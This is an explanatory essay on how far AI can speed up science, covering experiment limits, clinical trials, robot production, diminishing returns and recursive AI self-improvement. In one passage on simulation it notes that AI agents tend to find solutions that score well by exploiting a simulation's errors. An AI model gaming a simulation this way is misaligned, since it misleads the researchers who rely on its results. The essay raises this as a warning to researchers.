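If a laboratory can run only a few experiments, it can still make faster progress by running better ones. Suppose a plant breeder needs six rounds of tests to find a good variety, and each round takes one growing season. If an AI system helped her choose plants well enough to need only four rounds, the project would go 1.5 times as fast, even though each round would still take a full season. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale that no person could match.

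There is some evidence for this. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. According to Google DeepMind, neither of his drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring. This is a good result, but the sample is tiny. If two of the five drugs worked, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

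Scientists can also systematically overlook important variables when they choose experiments. They usually prefer simple models and run experiments where those models make different predictions. Suppose the microbiologist has two models of how her bacteria grow, and both include sugar and temperature but leave out acidity. The models make different predictions about sugar, so she varies the sugar. Their predictions don't depend on acidity, so she never varies it and won't discover that it matters.

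*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery in a chain of hypotheses* (2026) describes this blind spot in a controlled test with three variables. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the true law in all ten of the trials in which it took measurements at three or more points across one of the variables. It could revise its equations well once the data revealed an anomaly, but it had difficulty collecting such data. The paper proposes spreading the first measurements over wide, unexplored gaps, then concentrating on anything odd. DeBardeleben similarly wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn their shared assumptions. Both proposals use scarce experiments on questions that will often prove uninteresting.

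Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without a good reason, because experiments remain slow and expensive.

### Simulation and existing data

The best evidence that a prediction can replace an experiment comes from work on protein shapes. Working out the shape of a single protein with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The company's AlphaFold system predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, and its database contains about 200 million predictions. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists know which parts to check in the laboratory.

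AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over half a century. Few other fields have such a large and consistent set of measurements. A company that wanted a similar model to predict how new alloys wear would first have to run wear tests on a great many alloys.

In most fields, simulation is more useful as a filter. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate materials are good, and a simulation correctly classifies 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It passes nine good ones and 99 bad ones, and wrongly rejects one good material. The laboratory then has to test 108 materials instead of 1,000, and about one in 12 will be good instead of one in 100.

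Tomašev and colleagues recommend this use but warn against replacing the experiment with a simulation. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well by exploiting a simulation's errors. If a simulation underestimates how fast alloys rust, an agent searching millions of them may well pick the ones with the largest errors.

Some discoveries may need no new experiment because the data already exist. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory and colleagues at the University of Michigan and OpenAI are compiling the Scientific Challenge Atlas, a list of problems that AI might solve with existing data. Dnews' *Η AI φτιάχνει χάρτη για τα προβλήματα* reports that the first four problems are in physics and that the group hopes for solutions within six to 12 months. But existing data can't answer every question. Medical records may show that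 patients who took a certain pill lived longer, but those patients may have been healthier to begin with. To find out whether the pill helped, researchers generally have to give it to some patients and not to others.

### Clinical trials

A new drug has to pass three phases of tests on people before regulators will normally approve it. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Main question | People in the trial | Length |
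|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years |
| 3 | Does it work in a large group, and is it safe over a longer time? | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years |

The trial phases alone can take from about two years to more than six. The whole process can take a decade, including the earlier laboratory and animal tests, the gaps between phases and the final review. If a drug needs four years of laboratory research and then eight years of trials and approval, Amdahl's law implies that an AI system that did the laboratory research instantly would make the whole project only 1.5 times as fast.

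Better computers have not made drugs cheaper to develop so far. Research cited by Tomašev and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubled roughly every nine years, despite advances in computerised drug design and automated testing. Rising trial costs are a major reason, and new drugs also have to improve on a growing number of existing ones.

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring an early sign of success. Doctors can judge an HIV drug within months by how far it lowers the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting for patients to fall ill. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and so seemed likely to save lives. When researchers ran a trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. AI might find new early signs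 in medical records, but researchers would need long trials to show that each sign predicts how patients fare.

Overlapping the trial phases has worked at least once, for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. The companies gave it to the first volunteers in April 2020 and eventually enrolled about 44,000 people. By mid-November, 170 volunteers had caught the disease, 162 of them in the placebo group. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December, three weeks after the companies applied and less than eight months after the first volunteers received it.

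Most drugs can't be developed that fast. The companies had so much financial support that they could risk paying for a large trial before the small ones had finished. The virus was also spreading so quickly that volunteers soon caught it, while a trial of a drug for a slow disease has to wait for the disease to progress.

Enrolling more patients can shorten that wait. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 300 heart attacks before statisticians can tell whether the drug works, and 3% of the patients have one each year. The trial then needs 10,000 patient-years, which could mean 2,500 patients for four years or 10,000 patients for one. The shorter trial would miss any side effect that appears only in the third year.

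AI could help find those patients by searching medical records for people who qualify. Tomašev and colleagues think this may relieve the shortage of volunteers, but they don't estimate how much time it would save. They also expect some obstacles to remain, such as distrust of researchers and long journeys to the hospital. AI could even make recruitment harder. If it designs a separate treatment for each of ten subtypes of a cancer, each trial can recruit only patients with the matching subtype.

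Better predictions of which drugs will fail could also let companies avoid starting those trials. If one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, and better predictions raised that to two in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each success. Each successful drug would still take as long as before, but the same hospitals and volunteers could test twice as many of them.

AI has so far made more progress with paperwork than with experiments. In the spring of 2026 the Pistoia Alliance, an association of life-science companies, surveyed 300 industry leaders. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% in laboratory experiments. Companies still have a person check every document before it goes to a regulator. If a company writes its application in a week instead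 of three months, the regulator still takes ten months to review it.

Regulators could also use AI to read drug applications faster, but they would find it harder to shorten the period in which patients take the drug and doctors watch for harm, because that period produces the evidence regulators need. Ethical rules also limit trials. Doctors may generally assign patients to treatments at random only while experts are unsure which is better, so an AI system can't test ideas on patients as freely as a company tests two versions of a website.

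### The supply of robots and laboratories

Many experiments wait for a machine or a technician, and more of both would shorten the queue. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. He added that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

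Sharing automated labs would help. Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space and instrument time to people who want to test AI-generated ideas, and reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities. Ginkgo Bioworks already sells time in its own automated labs. In March, according to R&D World, it launched a service in which a scientist describes a procedure in ordinary language and an AI agent immediately tells them what it would cost to run.

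The most ambitious reply is that AI will remove the shortage. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that physical work will speed up in stages. At first, AI will direct human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch what they do and tell them how to do it better. A laboratory technician could work this way without robots.

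Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice would make the average worker about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and people who lost office jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. These multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down.

The estimate is very uncertain. It is based partly on how much more the best workers and firms produce than average ones, and it assumes that advice can close most of the gap. But the best firms may also have better machines and more skilled staff, which advice alone can't provide. A former accountant, for example, would need time to become a good laboratory technician, even with an AI system advising her.

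In the next stage, robots would build more robots and the factories to make them. Forethought estimates how long their number would take to double. American manufacturers' machines and buildings are worth about twice the value the manufacturers add each year, so if all of that added value went into new factories, the stock of machines and buildings would double in about two years. Robots working day and night under expert AI management might double it in one.

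The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $40,000 a year. If the robot works three times as many hours and twice as fast, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to between one and two years because a new factory takes that long to build, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would do the planning that people are now paid to do.

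The doubling time matters a great deal to science. A hundredfold increase in robots takes between six and seven doublings. That would take 40 years at the rate of the last doubling of the world's robots, which took six years, but less than seven years at one doubling a year. Forethought also expects robots to get easier to make as their number grows, so that the pace of growth doubles each time the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. If the pace started at one doubling a year and doubled after every three doublings in number, the hundredfold increase would take under five years. Forethought thinks robots might eventually double in number within days or weeks, because fruit flies can.

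Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the conclusions. Its calculation of steady growth ignores limits on resources, although robots need metals, motors and electricity. Its first estimate counts the output of all manufacturers, including those that can't switch to making robot arms, such as biscuit factories. Both estimates assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. The spills and jams in today's laboratories suggest that this is still some way off.

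Even if the forecast were right, more robots would shorten queues but not growing seasons.

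## Whether faster projects add up to faster progress

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) point out in *Could AI slow science?*. The two Princeton computer scientists argue that, by the available measures, progress has stayed constant or even slowed. If they are right, a field can produce far more research without learning much faster, and AI that speeds up every project might have the same result.

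### Discoveries that get harder

Economists split a field's progress into two factors:

progress = research effort × research productivity

Effort is the number of researchers, which AI systems could increase, and productivity is how much progress each researcher makes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured both for computer chips. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed less than an eighteenth as much. Bloom and his coauthors found the same pattern in agriculture and medicine, measuring progress by crop yields and life expectancy.

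The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Going from one billion transistors to two billion is the same percentage gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but it adds a million times as many transistors, so the number added per researcher has risen sharply. Economists prefer percentages because economic growth is also measured that way.

An invented example shows what falling productivity could mean for AI. Suppose 1,000 researchers are improving machines that read 100 units of DNA per dollar, and together they add two units a year, or 2%. Each researcher always adds the same number of units a year, so once the machines read 200 units per dollar, the yearly gain is only 1%. Then suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as fast.

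| Years since AI arrived | Units of DNA per dollar | Effort compared with before | Productivity compared with before | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 1/2 | 10% |
| 15 | 400 | 10 | 1/4 | 5% |
| 45 | 1,000 | 10 | 1/10 | 2% |

Progress is ten times as fast at first, but after 45 years the growth rate has fallen back to what it was before AI. The field has still gained a great deal, because without AI the machines would have reached only 190 units. But to keep growing at 20% a year, its research effort would also have had to grow by 20% a year.

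Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that easy discoveries run out like this. In the 1890s, people thought physics was nearly complete, just before a revolution in the subject. New fields such as genetics and computer science also bring new easy problems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that harder discoveries may partly explain slowdowns within a field. If so, AI might do more for progress by opening up new fields than by speeding up work in old ones.

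### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, assumes much more than fast programming. The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. Such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Millions of copies could run at once, and they could control laboratory robots or tell human scientists which experiments to do. Amodei means an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, and he says sceptical biologists wrongly imagine a tool for analysing data.

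Even so, Amodei doesn't expect instant results. He says AI will be limited by slow experiments, scarce data, laws, habits and physics itself, and that some systems are so chaotic that no intelligence could predict them much further ahead than we can now. He thinks these limits will hold AI back most at the beginning. Later, AI might get around some of them, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

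His argument for a tenfold gain depends on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several, which suggests that success comes from skill rather than luck. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

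Major discoveries also often come later than they could have. Amodei writes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most of that delay came before anyone had shown by experiment that CRISPR worked as an immune system. Biologists noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987, the experiment came in 2007, and the editing tool followed five years later. Cleverer researchers might have been quicker, but they would have needed many of the same experiments.

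The total gain also depends on what happens to the other half of progress. If major discoveries come ten times as fast and everything else continues as before, biology as a whole progresses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. If biologists need the slow half to use the fast half, Amdahl's law applies and the gain is only 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Amodei's forecast therefore requires the rest of biology to speed up too. He expects this because he thinks most of it follows from the major discoveries. In medicine, though, the work that follows a discovery includes years of clinical trials.

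### AI research that speeds itself up

Better machines did not increase the number of researchers in the DNA example, but better AI might enlarge the workforce in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research and produce better AI systems, which enlarge the research workforce again. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the many terms later writers coined for it, most of which nobody else adopted.

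Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. If an AI system needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. They put the range at 2 million to 200 million researchers, and assume that an AI system with expert skills would cost about as much to run as today's models.

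To see whether the loop would speed up or fade, they use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Once AI does all the research, and the workforce grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, the equation becomes

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ (lambda) describes how strongly progress responds to extra research effort, and β (beta) describes how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves. If λ and β are equal, the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder discoveries, and growth continues at a steady rate. If λ is larger, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Both were equal to 1 in the DNA example, but growth still faded because the workforce stayed the same size.

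Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used past data from three areas of AI research to estimate the ratio of λ to β, with central values of 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the next nine doublings would take about 17 months. After that, AI progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

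These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the margin of error includes ratios below 1, at which the loop fades. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would probably duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies were using many more chips during the same years, and that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. If λ were 0.9, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last. However, the estimates mostly leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and including them could raise the ratio.

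The calculation also leaves out waiting time. The ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, companies would have to improve models without retraining them from the start, or learn to train them much faster.

Experiments also need chips, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because researchers can sometimes use very small models to predict how large ones will behave.

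So far, the loop doesn't seem strong enough to sustain itself. In July 2026 Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR (2026) describes as simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. The paper examines when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or chips. Chan and colleagues cite it for the conclusion that productivity gains from AI have not reached that point, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that AI can't yet develop its own successor without people, and that it won't inevitably become able to. Whitfill worked on the estimates of λ and β, the study of computing power and the July paper, so much of the evidence on both sides comes from a small circle of researchers.

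Forecasters consider a large acceleration possible but unlikely. Specialists in the International AI Safety Report's pilot study gave a threefold acceleration of AI research a median chance of 20%, so they must consider a tenfold acceleration over the same period no more likely. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that physical and practical limits would eventually make any acceleration level off, but nobody knows when.

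### Weak links

Much more capable AI might still do little for the rest of science. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman systems may not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulations take time. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such steps "weak links". In their model of the economy, automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because the tasks that people still do hold back the automated ones.

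For example, if everything an economy produces takes equal amounts of thinking and physical work, and AI does the thinking instantly, the same workers can produce twice as much. Making the AI a million times better at thinking adds nothing. Further growth depends on how fast machines take over the physical work. If they take over a tenth of what remains each year, output rises by 11% a year, and if they take over a hundredth, it rises by 1%.

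Tom Davidson and three economists, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, found that AI could in principle produce explosive growth despite hard-to-automate tasks if it took over both software and hardware research quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much they will hold back the others.

Blekhman compares the hopes for AI in science to the productivity paradox. American companies bought huge numbers of computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity grew slowly until the mid-1990s. Many economists think firms first had to reorganise their work around computers. If laboratories also need time to reorganise, slow progress in the next few years would not rule out a large gain later.

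### Why AI might slow science down

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could even slow progress. They compare producing research faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when a field publishes more, they tend to concentrate on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas. Universities also judge scientists partly by how many papers they publish, which discourages them from spending years on a risky idea that might lead to only one.

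Some evidence suggests that progress has slowed. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that prize committees take longer to recognise them. One study also found that a shrinking share of papers are "disruptive", meaning that later papers cite them without also citing the older work they built on. But by that measure, the paper on AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, was not disruptive.

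They argue that most scientists have little training in software engineering and that reviewers don't normally check a paper's code, so mistakes can spread widely. A 2016 study found that one in five genetics papers had errors related to Excel, which had, for example, changed the gene name Septin 2 to 2 September. Kapoor and Narayanan have also collected mistakes in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Scientists who can get a program from AI in an afternoon may make such mistakes more often.

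Errors alone probably would not make progress slower than before. Suppose a field publishes 100 results a year and 90 are correct. If AI triples the number of results and doubles the error rate, the field gets 240 correct results. But if scientists can still read only 100 results a year and can't tell which are wrong, they read about 80 correct ones instead of 90. The conclusion that progress would slow therefore depends on a limit to how much scientists can read and check. AI might raise that limit, and Kapoor and Narayanan urge developers to build tools that find errors in scientific code instead of more tools for reviewing the literature.

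They also worry that AI will make better predictions from wrong theories. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth could predict the planets' movements accurately by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their model. More accurate predictions would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre. An AI system that predicts well could similarly give scientists less reason to look for a better explanation.

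Answering a field's main questions can even drive people out of it. In the 1970s, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the most important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained, and that neighbouring fields would have advanced faster if people had stayed. Part of the problem was that newcomers found his results hard to understand, as many mathematicians now find AI-written proofs.

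A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about the AI of July 2025, while people like Amodei are forecasting very different systems. The objection is fair if the essay is read as an argument against Amodei, but it is less helpful to a scientist who uses a coding agent today, because her university still counts her papers. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI may not have this effect in every field, and that better incentives could prevent it.

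### Evidence on research output

One of the most encouraging studies of AI in research turned out to be unreliable. A much-cited 2024 paper reported that scientists in a large company's materials laboratory discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or findings.

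Most of the remaining evidence compares scientists who use AI with those who don't. In a letter to two US senators, *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the 2024 version of a study by Hao and colleagues. The study found that scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers than their peers, received three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. But the most ambitious researchers may have adopted AI first, as with Anthropic's survey of social scientists. The 2024 version also predates the widespread use of coding agents, so it can't show what happens when scientists stop writing their own programs.

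Hao and colleagues' 2026 study in *Nature* also found that, across six fields, research using AI moved towards problems with plenty of data and away from raising new questions. The range of topics narrowed too. *AI won't fix a broken system*, in The Biologist, cites the study together with a 2025 paper in *Science* by Kusumegi and colleagues, who linked the use of language models to scientists writing more papers.

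These studies count papers and citations, which are poor measures of progress. In AI research, people can also test the systems that the research produces. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that some AI researchers were putting their names on nearly 100 papers a year while progress in the field seemed mostly flat. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI systems can complete, suggest otherwise. Chan and colleagues note that these horizons used to double about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. But companies were also training their models on far more chips, so the time horizons can't show how much of the improvement came from faster research.
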